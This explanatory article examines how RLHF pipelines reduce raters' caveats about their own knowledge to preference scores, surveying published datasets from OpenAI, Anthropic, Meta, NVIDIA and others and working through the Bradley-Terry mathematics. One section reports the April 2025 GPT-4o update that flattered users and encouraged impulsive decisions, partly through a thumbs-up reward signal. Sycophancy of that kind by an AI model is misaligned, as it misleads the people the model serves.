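# What Is Lost When Raters' Written Caveats Are Reduced to a Preference Score

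## What does a preference pipeline record, and what is a rater's caveat?

Developers of AI chatbots pay people to compare the chatbots' answers and train later versions on the results, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, whom papers call a rater, annotator or labeler, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such picks to score any answer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. Raters often know things about their picks that the picks don't show, such as that they lacked the training to judge a medical answer or ran out of time before checking a date. A caveat is a remark of this kind in the rater's own words.

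In December 2024 Google began requiring some of its raters to write such remarks. Contractors at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing firm, assess answers from Google's Gemini models. Until that month they could skip prompts far outside their expertise, and were instructed to do so if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)." TechCrunch then saw a new version of the guidelines, which Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, they could still skip a prompt only if the prompt or answer was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms. One contractor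 objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better at it.

Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, so a person with no medical training can still say something useful about the layout of a medical answer. It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that in aggregate they help measure how well its systems work. In September 2025 Google repeated this to Varsha Bansal of the Guardian, adding "or models" after "algorithms". The sociologist Antonio Casilli reprinted her article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). The ratings may still affect Google's systems indirectly, since a company that measures its systems presumably acts on the measurements. But by Google's account the ratings are not training data, and what happened to the notes is not public. The episode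 is good evidence that raters have caveats to give, but no evidence that anyone trained Gemini on an uninformed choice.

The raters knew little more. One told Bansal that they had no idea where their work went or what it was for. She described the task as reading a prompt and two sample responses, then choosing the response that best fitted the guidelines. This kind of comparison is also the basic unit of RLHF.

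### From a choice to a score

In an invented example, a user on lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A says in three tidy sentences that ibuprofen is fine. Answer B, which is longer and clumsier, warns that the two drugs together can strain the kidneys and raise blood pressure, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A rater picks A and types into a comment box: "No medical background. A reads better."

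*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard pipeline into three phases. In the first, the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on examples of good answers. The second, reward modelling, uses the rater's choices as training data, in triples of the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The triple leaves out the rater's comment about medical background, which the developer may discard or keep in another column of the file.

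The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned chatbot with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and an answer. To fit those numbers to the choices, developers need a rule that connects scores to picks. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each answer as having a hidden strength and each human choice as a noisy sign of it:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

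Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten to both changes nothing, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the triples:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The formula then gives a probability of $\sigma(-0.6)$, about 0.35, that a rater prefers A. Since the rater did prefer A, the loss is about 1.04. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If they reach 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to about 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. A pharmacist who picked A after careful thought would have produced the same triple, and so the same adjustment.

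In the last phase the chatbot writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the chatbot as it stood before this phase. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the two drift apart, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. Without it the chatbot could wander off into odd text on which the reward model's scores mean little. No rater reads most of these new answers. Whatever the raters knew about drugs and kidneys, or did not know, now acts only through the score.

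One ranking can also produce many training comparisons. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. A labeler who lacked the knowledge to judge the answers to one prompt could therefore contribute as many as 36 comparisons, all affected by that same lack of knowledge.

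Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It replaces each score in the loss above with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more likely the chatbot is to give that answer than it was when this training began. Minimising the loss then trains the chatbot itself on the same triples of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer.

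Rating interfaces often collect more than the triple. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", some with a tie in the middle. Anthropic had its raters use an eight-point scale but reduced the result to a simple choice between A and B for the reward model. An early Anthropic interface also gave the rater room for notes on the conversation. It is hard to say how common such notes are in commercial work. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline, and says that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

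### Kinds of caveat

Raters can be unsure for quite different reasons. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of caveat | Invented example | What might settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No expertise | "I have never studied pharmacology." | A rater who has |
| Not verified | "I ran out of time before looking up the two court cases." | More time and a search engine |
| Only part judged | "I rated the explanation and ignored the code." | Someone who can read the code |
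| Near tie | "I went back and forth. They are almost the same." | Possibly nothing |
| Unclear prompt | "Does the user want a summary or a translation?" | The user |
| Unclear criterion | "A is friendlier, B is more accurate. Which counts for more?" | The developer |

The right-hand column shows why the kinds are kept separate. A second rater with a pharmacy degree would help with the ibuprofen question but not with a prompt that nobody can interpret.

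The GlobalLogic instruction covered two kinds of caveat at once. A contractor who rates "the parts of the prompt you understand" has judged only part of the answer, because they lack the expertise to judge the rest. The note that Google asked for gives that reason, but unless the contractor also writes down which parts the rating covers, a reader can't tell whether a high mark refers to the chemistry or to the bullet points. Contractors also may not always have been able to rate only what they understood. One of them, in the *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reprint, recalled getting a question on astrophysics and another on mathematics, having "no knowledge" of either, and being told to check the accuracy anyway.

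Raters often leave claims unverified because of their working conditions. Another GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of roughly 500 words each. Even an expert could honestly write "not verified" with that time limit.

Unclear prompts are fairly common. InstructGPT's labelers were told to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, yet 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set were still tagged "ambiguous". Doubt about the criterion is a different problem, because the developer can resolve it by choosing a rule and may later choose a different one. OpenAI told the same labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The right choice between a helpful answer and a truthful one therefore depended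 on the stage of the project.

The near-tie caveat in the table, "They are almost the same," can mean that the answers are nearly equal or that the rater couldn't see the difference. A cardiologist may write it in the first sense and a novice in the second. Many interfaces don't let raters say either. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely include an option for indifference because it seems to convey no useful information about the two answers. Omitting the option is reasonable enough when training a reward model requires only the winning answer, but less reasonable for anyone who wants to know whether the win meant anything.

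Raters can also abstain, which means declining to choose. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study in which practising attorneys graded AI outputs on 30 tasks, the attorneys could skip tasks outside their expertise, as GlobalLogic's contractors once could. Skipping keeps uninformed ratings out of the data, but it also discards whatever the rater could have judged, such as whether the answer was readable. A rating with a caveat preserves that partial judgement, but only for someone who reads the caveat.

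### Reasons, confidence and strength

Suppose a rater writes, "A is better organised. Its last paragraph repeats the first. I did not check the dose." The first sentence is a rationale, a reason for preferring one answer. The second is a critique, since it identifies a fault that the chatbot could correct. Only the third is a caveat, a statement about the rater's own work. Most experiments with written feedback have used rationales or critiques, so a gain from training on those is not enough to show that training on caveats would help.

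*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, includes the first two kinds of text. Raters justified each preference in one or two sentences, which is a rationale. They also explained each answer's helpfulness score in two to ten sentences without mentioning the other answer, which is close to a critique. The guidelines told raters to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that..." in these longer explanations. This rule keeps the text tidy and uniform, but it also rules out the most natural way to write a caveat, as in "I could not run this code."

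*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides similar evidence from an earlier dataset in the same series. A language model classified what raters mentioned in their justifications. About 90% of the justifications mentioned qualities close to the ones in the guidelines, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned features linked to flattering the user. These are all properties of the answers, so the count doesn't show how often raters wrote about their own limits, though the guidelines gave them little reason to.

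A rater's stated confidence, given as a number or level, comes closer to a caveat but doesn't record why the rater is unsure. A novice guessing about ibuprofen and a pharmacist comparing two nearly identical answers might both report 60%. A more knowledgeable rater could improve on the novice's rating but might not be able to improve on the pharmacist's.

Preference strength is how much better the rater finds the chosen answer, which is separate from how confident the rater is. A rater can be certain that a difference is tiny, and the rater in the ibuprofen example should be unsure about a difference that is very large if answer B is right. Meta's scale for *Llama 2* (2023) combined strength and confidence. Raters had to choose an answer and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". Someone who chose the last option might have compared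 the two answers carefully and found no difference, or might have understood neither. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta named the lowest level "marginally better", which measures strength more cleanly but leaves no option for a rater who is unsure.

The rater's doubt can also be confused with doubt expressed in the chatbot's answer, which developers sometimes ask raters to judge. In *MetaFaith* (2025), three graduate students in language processing compared sets of chatbot answers on 120 examples and marked which set conveyed the model's confidence or uncertainty in a more helpful, reliable and informative way. A student could be completely sure of that verdict. In the ibuprofen example, answer B expresses doubt by including the advice to ask a pharmacist, while the rater's own uncertainty is in the comment box. The training pair trains the reward model to give a higher score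 to the other answer, which expresses no doubt.

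## What have documented pipelines done with raters' doubts and notes?

The ibuprofen rater's comment included a caveat, "No medical background", and a rationale, "A reads better". Several developers with published methods collected rationales, and several let raters express part of such a caveat through a button or a number. None of the papers discussed below reports training on raters' remarks about their own limits. The pipelines differ more in how they treated ties, weak preferences and skipped tasks, and the developers usually had a reason for what they discarded.

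### "Unable to compare"

The oldest of these pipelines had one of the cleaner ways of handling doubt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from human comparisons. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair on average. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them.

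A database stored each pair with a distribution $\mu$ over the two clips. Preferring the first clip gave it all the weight, so $\mu = (1, 0)$, while "equally good" became $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The reward model then minimised

$$-\mu(1)\log P(\text{first preferred}) - \mu(2)\log P(\text{second preferred})$$

With equal weights, this loss is lowest when the two scores are the same, so a tie pulls the scores together. Pairs that a contractor couldn't compare never entered the database, so they didn't affect any score. Under this scheme, the ibuprofen rater could have chosen "unable to compare", and neither the tidy but dangerous answer nor the safer one would have gained anything from the rating.

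Pressing the button didn't record a reason. The clips might have been too short, or the one- or two-sentence task description might not have covered what the robot was doing, but the researchers would see the same missing row in either case.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by the contractors who did choose. Their model assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. This is a sensible way to avoid treating human choices as infallible, but the allowance was the same for every contractor and every pair, whether the person was certain or guessing.

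### Notes on summaries, and ten minutes of ratings

The public dataset behind OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A typical record includes the rater's choice, an identifier for the rater, a confidence number and a written note on each summary, so the dataset appears well suited to a study of caveats.

OpenAI collected the notes to expose ambiguities in the summaries that a reader who already knows the post would miss. Before seeing the post, the rater read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. The rater could edit this "naive interpretation" later. In the example record, a driver in the Netherlands asks how to get an investigation into the speed of the car that hit theirs. The rater wrote "Was the accident caused by driving fast." about one summary and "Unclear what happened." about the other.

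That second note criticizes the summary because someone who had read nothing else couldn't tell what had happened. The rater still chose that summary, with a confidence of 8. Anyone who searched the dataset for words like "unclear" or "not sure" and counted the hits as doubts about the choice would wrongly include criticisms like this one.

The confidence number is closer to a caveat, since OpenAI's raters used its nine-point scale to record how sure they were that one summary was better. OpenAI used the more confident labels to choose between finished reward models, and it kept the less confident ones in the training data because leaving them out hurt accuracy. The labelling website also let raters raise concerns about a question or explain a decision. The example record has no field for those remarks, so an outside researcher can see that a rater was unsure but not why.

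A year later, OpenAI collected far more information about each comparison and again trained on very little of it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with quoted references. Comparing two of its answers took a rater about ten minutes. The rater could flag a question that made no sense or that nobody should answer, then rated how trustworthy each answer's references were and marked every claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. Next, the rater compared the answers on separate criteria, such as coherence and unsupported information. Finally, the rater gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle.

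The reward model received only the overall verdict. The researchers merged "much better" with "better", so the labels did not record how strongly a rater preferred one answer. They kept ties as soft labels of 50%, which works like the $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ above.

In one experiment, researchers trained the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well as the verdict, hoping the extra task would teach it something useful. The model's accuracy on held-out comparisons did not improve significantly, which suggests that richer records do not necessarily produce better reward models.

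The extra ratings, though, described the answers, not the raters' limits. For most of the project, raters could skip every step except the verdict in nine comparisons out of ten, so some labels may have been sparse. The steps may also have already improved the verdicts, since the researchers designed the procedure to reduce noise in the final rating.

Towards the end of the WebGPT project, the researchers removed the flags for bad questions because they felt that raters were overusing them. Developers could remove any channel for caveats for the same reason, since when they see many flags they have to decide whether the questions are bad or raters are using the flag as an easy way out. The researchers also did not ask raters to research the facts independently, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. Raters only had to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported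 each claim. Non-experts could therefore do the task honestly, but the caveat "I did not check this elsewhere" applied to almost every rating.

The public WebGPT dataset has 19,578 comparisons, each with the question, the quotations, the answers and a score between −1 and 1. The score shows how strongly the rater preferred one answer, which training did not use. The listed fields do not include the claim-by-claim annotations, so nobody outside OpenAI can use this release to repeat the failed experiment or improve on it.

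### Weak preferences at Anthropic and Meta

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model, choose between two replies at each turn and indicate how strong their preference was. Anthropic left out every comparison at the weakest strength and weighted the rest equally.

Deleting comparisons that were nearly coin-flips is defensible, but it discards information that the soft labels in WebGPT keep. If two replies really are equally good, a reward model can learn from the comparison to give no weight to whatever separates them, such as an extra paragraph.

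Anthropic also "did not expect crowdworkers to fact-check our models significantly", and noticed that they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. So the caveat "not verified" applied to much of the dataset by design. Because Anthropic already knew this, repeating the caveat on thousands of rows would have added little, and a note from a worker who had clicked the link would have been more useful.

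Meta kept its weakest level, which for *Llama 2* was the combined "negligibly better/ unsure", and used the four levels to adjust the loss. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the formula, here in the notation used earlier:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. In the ibuprofen example, training ended with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and a loss of 0.37. With a margin of 3, the same scores would give a loss of 2.31, and training would keep pushing them apart.

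Setting the margin $m$ to zero gives the ordinary loss, in which a choice counts in full. An "unsure" pick with no margin would therefore raise the chosen answer's score exactly as a plain pick does, and only stronger preferences would be treated differently. A developer who wanted unsure raters to count for less would need a soft label or a smaller weight.

Meta found that the margin made its reward model more accurate on pairs whose answers clearly differed. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements with more data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is still to reduce graded ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer. Various developers have benefited from the extra information, but there is still no standard way to use it.

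### What NVIDIA removed from HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is unusually easy to criticise because NVIDIA documented the information it lost more fully than the other developers here did. The others may have lost as much without publishing the figures.

The data vendor, Scale AI, sent each task to three to five raters, who compared two responses on a six-point scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. NVIDIA left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences, citing Anthropic and Llama 2 as precedents.

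Some evidence supports this reasoning. The same raters had also scored each answer separately for helpfulness. When two answers had equal scores, the raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so a forced choice can reveal differences that a five-point score hides.

But the guidelines also told raters to prefer the shorter answer if the answers were tied in every other respect, so three raters who all saw a tie could agree perfectly by following the rule. Some of that 45.5% may reflect a real difference in quality and some only a difference in length, and the recorded preference looks the same either way. The guidelines also told raters who were unsure about correctness to search the internet. This is better than a caveat if the search settles the matter, but otherwise the rater still has to pick an answer.

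NVIDIA then removed ratings and tasks in several steps:

1. Raters could skip a task that they were unable to rate effectively, and NVIDIA excluded every "Neither response is valid" rating. As a result, somewhat under 10% of the samples had fewer than three useful ratings.
2. For each task NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to each other. If even those three spanned more than two points, it dropped the task. Ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. This step removed 10% of tasks, on the grounds that nobody could confidently estimate the true preference.
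3. NVIDIA averaged the three ratings and rounded the result. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average about −0.33, which rounds to zero. Another 22% of samples came out at zero, and NVIDIA excluded them from training because a near-zero average signals low confidence and might add noise.

That left 7,118 pairs. The parent dataset had about 10,000 prompts, so roughly three in ten never reached the reward model.

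These filters detect disagreement between raters, which is a poor proxy for doubt within one rater. Suppose three people with no medical training each rate the tidy ibuprofen answer as slightly better, and a pharmacist rates the cautious answer as much better, giving ratings of −1, −1, −1 and 3. The filter keeps the three closest ratings, which are the novices', and drops the pharmacist's as an outlier. The pair then enters training as a unanimous win for the dangerous answer. A note reading "no medical background" on each novice's rating would have been a reason to favor the pharmacist's.

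NVIDIA reports that agreement between raters rose as it filtered the ratings. It measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa went from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filters delete disagreements. The final figure is weak evidence of whether the raters who agreed knew what they were talking about.

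NVIDIA also filtered the written justifications. It had given raters very little guidance on how to write them, and 7.6% contained no sentence naming a better answer. Some of these listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the answers, some compared the answers on a single aspect, and others said the two were equal, although the form had no such option.

NVIDIA wanted every justification in one format so that a program could find the verdict in it. It considered having a language model rewrite the ones that didn't fit, but the model might make things up. It also considered adding a verdict automatically from the rater's score, but the added sentence might repeat or contradict the text. It decided that 7.6% more data wasn't worth the risk and left those justifications out. This is hard to fault as engineering, but it also removed the comments of raters who had no tie button and wrote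 in the comment box that the responses were tied. NVIDIA did not publish how many raters did this.

For a smaller set with one justification per task, NVIDIA chose at random among raters whose own choice matched the overall preference, which excluded raters who disagreed. The fuller set of 24,698 justifications includes tasks with a tied average. NVIDIA trained some reward models on the justifications, but as rationales for a verdict, and the format it required had no specific place for a caveat.

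### Newer datasets with room for text

Two more recent projects gave raters a box to write in. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation and explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. One wrote that they preferred an answer "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace."

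Each explanation is attached to a single comparison, which makes it easier to use than the feedback in PRISM, an earlier dataset whose participants commented on a conversation after it ended. Zhang and colleagues list Anthropic's public dataset as having no written feedback. If Anthropic's raters wrote notes in the space its early interface provided, those notes are not in that release.

Meta asked raters for a reason, so most of the text is presumably rationale. Some raters may also have mentioned their own limits, and the more than 100,000 explanations would be worth searching for such remarks. Staff audited the explanations to check their quality, which could discourage raters from admitting that they had guessed. The paper's own training experiments use PRISM prompts with choices made by a language model, and they do not use the explanations.

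Community Alignment also treats disagreement quite differently from HelpSteer2-Preference. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts so that the researchers could see how preferences vary within a population. Meta collected the data partly to study splits that NVIDIA would delete as noise. Neither approach can show whether raters disagreed because their values differ or because they were guessing, but a sentence from each rater might.

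*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) concerns chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on memories about them. They chose from a scale running from "A much better" to "B much better", with "About the same" in the middle, and could add a note. In both of the paper's worked examples, the participant left the note blank.

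After quality checks, the researchers kept 821 judgements, including 148 ties, from 87 people. They used only the 291 "much better" judgements for the reward model, leaving out the other 530. They based this choice on a small repeat test in which ten participants rated the same pairs again three days later. Of 29 slight preferences, 17 pointed the same way the second time (58.6%), compared with 34 of 46 strong ones (73.9%). Slight preferences may well be less stable, but a gap of this size in so few repeats could also be chance.

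The notes do not appear among the model's inputs. A language model proposed criteria from the questions, memories, answers and choices, and a simple statistical model then weighted those criteria. If a participant had written "slightly better, but I no longer care about this question", the pipeline would have dropped both the rating and the explanation.

### The GPT-4o testers

Raters' doubts can also reach a developer outside the rating form. Anthropic invited its regular crowdworkers to a Slack channel where they could report problems. OpenAI ran a chat room where its summarisation raters discussed difficult comparisons, and it later surveyed the WebGPT contractors about, among other things, any shortcuts they took. This feedback can improve the instructions for all raters, but it doesn't attach a doubt to the comparison that prompted it, so the reward model still trains on that comparison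 with no record of the doubt.

In one well-known case, OpenAI overruled informal remarks from its testers. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update rather than hold it back on those impressions alone, and later called this "the wrong call".

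This was a release decision, not reward modelling. The testers weren't choosing between pairs of answers, and nobody reduced their impressions to a score for training. Their remarks expressed doubt about the model rather than about their own ability to judge it, so they weren't caveats. Separately, OpenAI says that training contributed to the flattery, partly through a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

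In this case, OpenAI gave its metrics more weight than a vague but correct remark from testers. It is harder to say what OpenAI should have concluded at the time, because the testers had not named sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also did not publish how often testers have had a similar feeling about updates that turned out fine. Afterwards, it promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy, so that a metric would cover the problem these testers had sensed.

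### What the record leaves open

None of these documents shows how the leading developers treat raters' comments in 2026. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its reward signals came from "a variety of sources", and listed correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among its considerations. It did not mention raters' written comments, so it could be discarding them, using them to check raters' work, or training on them. The Anthropic and Meta papers describe older systems, and it is not known what happened to the GlobalLogic notes.

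The table covers the pipelines for which papers or public datasets give enough detail to compare.

| Pipeline | What raters could enter | What the developers kept or released | What the reward model trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A preference, "equally good" or "unable to compare" | Preferences and ties | Preferences, with ties at 50% |
| OpenAI, summarisation | A choice, confidence, a reading of each summary, concerns and explanations | Choices, confidence and readings | Choices |
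| Nakano and colleagues | Flags, ratings of references and claims, comparisons on several criteria, an overall verdict | The overall verdict with its strength | The direction of the verdict, with ties at 50% |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | A choice and its strength | Choices above the weakest strength | Choices, all with equal weight |
| *Llama 2* | A choice at one of four levels, the lowest including "unsure" | Summary statistics | Choices, with a margin based on the level |
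| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Six strengths of preference, "neither valid", a skip, a written justification | Averaged preferences, and justifications that name a winner | Averaged preferences, with strength or justifications in some versions |
| Zhang and colleagues | A choice among four answers, with an explanation for 44% of comparisons | Choices and explanations | No use of the explanations in the paper's experiments |
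| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Five levels including a tie, and an optional note | 821 judgements | The direction of 291 "much better" choices |

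## What does a single score lose, in mathematical terms?

Most of these reward models learned only from which answer the rater chose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what such training recovers. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss brings the model's predicted probabilities as close as possible to the frequencies with which raters chose each answer. If a share $p$ of raters choose A over B, and some set of scores can reproduce all the frequencies in the data, then with enough data the gap between the two scores settles at

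$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

What the raters of this pair did or didn't know affects the scores only through $p$. Caveats therefore matter if the same $p$ can come from situations that a developer would want to treat differently. The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

### Guesses mixed with informed choices

Suppose A is the better answer and many raters compare it with B. Half of them know the subject and pick the better answer 90% of the time. The other half guess, so they pick it 50% of the time, and each of them writes a caveat. Assume that raters err independently, that A and B were equally likely to be the better answer before anyone rated them, and that nothing in the prompt or the answers shows who will guess.

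A developer who deletes the caveats sees one pile of labels with an accuracy of

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

The informed labels alone would give a score gap of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. The pooled labels give $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85.

The smaller gap weakens the later training of the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, shows that the best chatbot under the objective with the KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of A against B by nine, while a gap of 0.85 multiplies them by only 2.3. A developer could lower $\beta$ to compensate if guesses were equally common in every subject. But if raters guess more about pharmacology than about cooking, the chatbot is trained less strongly towards good answers in pharmacology,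 and no single $\beta$ corrects both.

The labels also carry less information. A label with accuracy $p$ reveals

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which answer is better. That is 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy and zero at 50%, so with the caveats attached the average label is worth 0.27 bits. At 70% accuracy it is worth 0.12. Deleting the caveats means that the developer needs more than twice as many labels to learn the same amount.

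These two kinds of damage need different repairs. A developer who knows that half the labels are guesses, but not which half, can fit the model $\tfrac12\sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac14$ in place of $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. Setting this equal to 0.7 gives $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.9$ and restores the gap of 2.20. Christiano and colleagues made this kind of correction with their fixed allowance for random answers. The correction doesn't restore the lost information, because the developer still can't tell the informed labels from the guesses.

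The order of the answers survives because guesses fall equally on both sides. A stays ahead, and more data will eventually show it. Pukdee and colleagues point out that an error in an estimated gap can reverse the order only if it is larger than the gap, which makes small gaps harder to learn. When they widened the smallest gaps between scores in a synthetic experiment, without changing any ranking, accuracy rose, and the gain shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

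With only a few raters per pair, guesses can decide the outcome. Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two doubtful raters who are each right 55% of the time pick B. A majority vote says B. Under the same assumptions of independent errors and even starting odds, Bayes' rule instead adds up each rater's log-odds of being right:

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} - 2\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 2.20 - 0.40 = 1.80$$

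The probability that A is better is therefore $\sigma(1.80)$, or about 86%. Eleven such doubtful raters would all have to choose B to outweigh the sure one.

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that this rule is optimal for voters of known accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), who analyse it in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption, since a developer can estimate the starting odds from data. Independence is questionable here. If both doubtful raters picked B because it looked tidier, the second vote adds little to the first, and the probability that A is better is slightly above 86%. Known accuracy is also a large assumption in practice. A rater who writes "not my field" has not given an accuracy of 55%, and Berend and Kontorovich show that when the developer has to estimate accuracies, no rule is best for every possible set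 of them.

Developers can follow the rule and still count doubtful votes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) includes an example with two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better voters alone. Giving each of the better voters three times the weight of the others raises the figure to 92.7%. The weaker voters then matter only when the two better ones disagree, and their majority is still better than a coin toss.

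Real raters differ in reliability by degree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm, and compared that with a random baseline for that person. Most people were more consistent than random, but inconsistency varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a model that allows for this by giving each rater a reliability $b$ and setting the probability of a choice to $\sigma(b\,\Delta)$, so that a rater who guesses has $b = 0$. Some versions let $b$ change with the type of prompt, since a rater can be reliable about recipes but not about drug interactions. A written caveat is evidence about $b$ for one particular comparison.

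### Style in place of correctness

Raters who can't judge an answer's accuracy may instead judge what they can, such as how well the answer reads, as the ibuprofen rater did. This does more harm than random guessing because it shifts scores in a consistent direction.

Now let A be the accurate but clumsy answer, the reverse of the ibuprofen pair. Compared with B, it is worth +2 on correctness and −1 on style, in Bradley-Terry units. Assume that the two values add, that all raters weight them the same way, and that raters choose with Bradley-Terry noise. Informed raters see both differences, so A is ahead by 1 and they choose it with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Uninformed raters see only the style difference, so A is behind by 1 and they choose it 27% of the time.

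If 70% of raters are uninformed, the share choosing A is

$$0.3 \times 0.73 + 0.7 \times 0.27 = 0.41$$

and the fitted score gap is $\ln(0.41/0.59)$, about −0.37, when the true gap is +1. The reward model has the sign wrong, and the chatbot will learn to prefer the less accurate answer. In this example the sign flips as soon as more than half of the raters are uninformed.

More ratings make matters worse. A majority picks A about 26% of the time with eleven raters drawn from this population, but only about 3% of the time with 101. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* proves that the majority can also be almost certain to choose wrongly.

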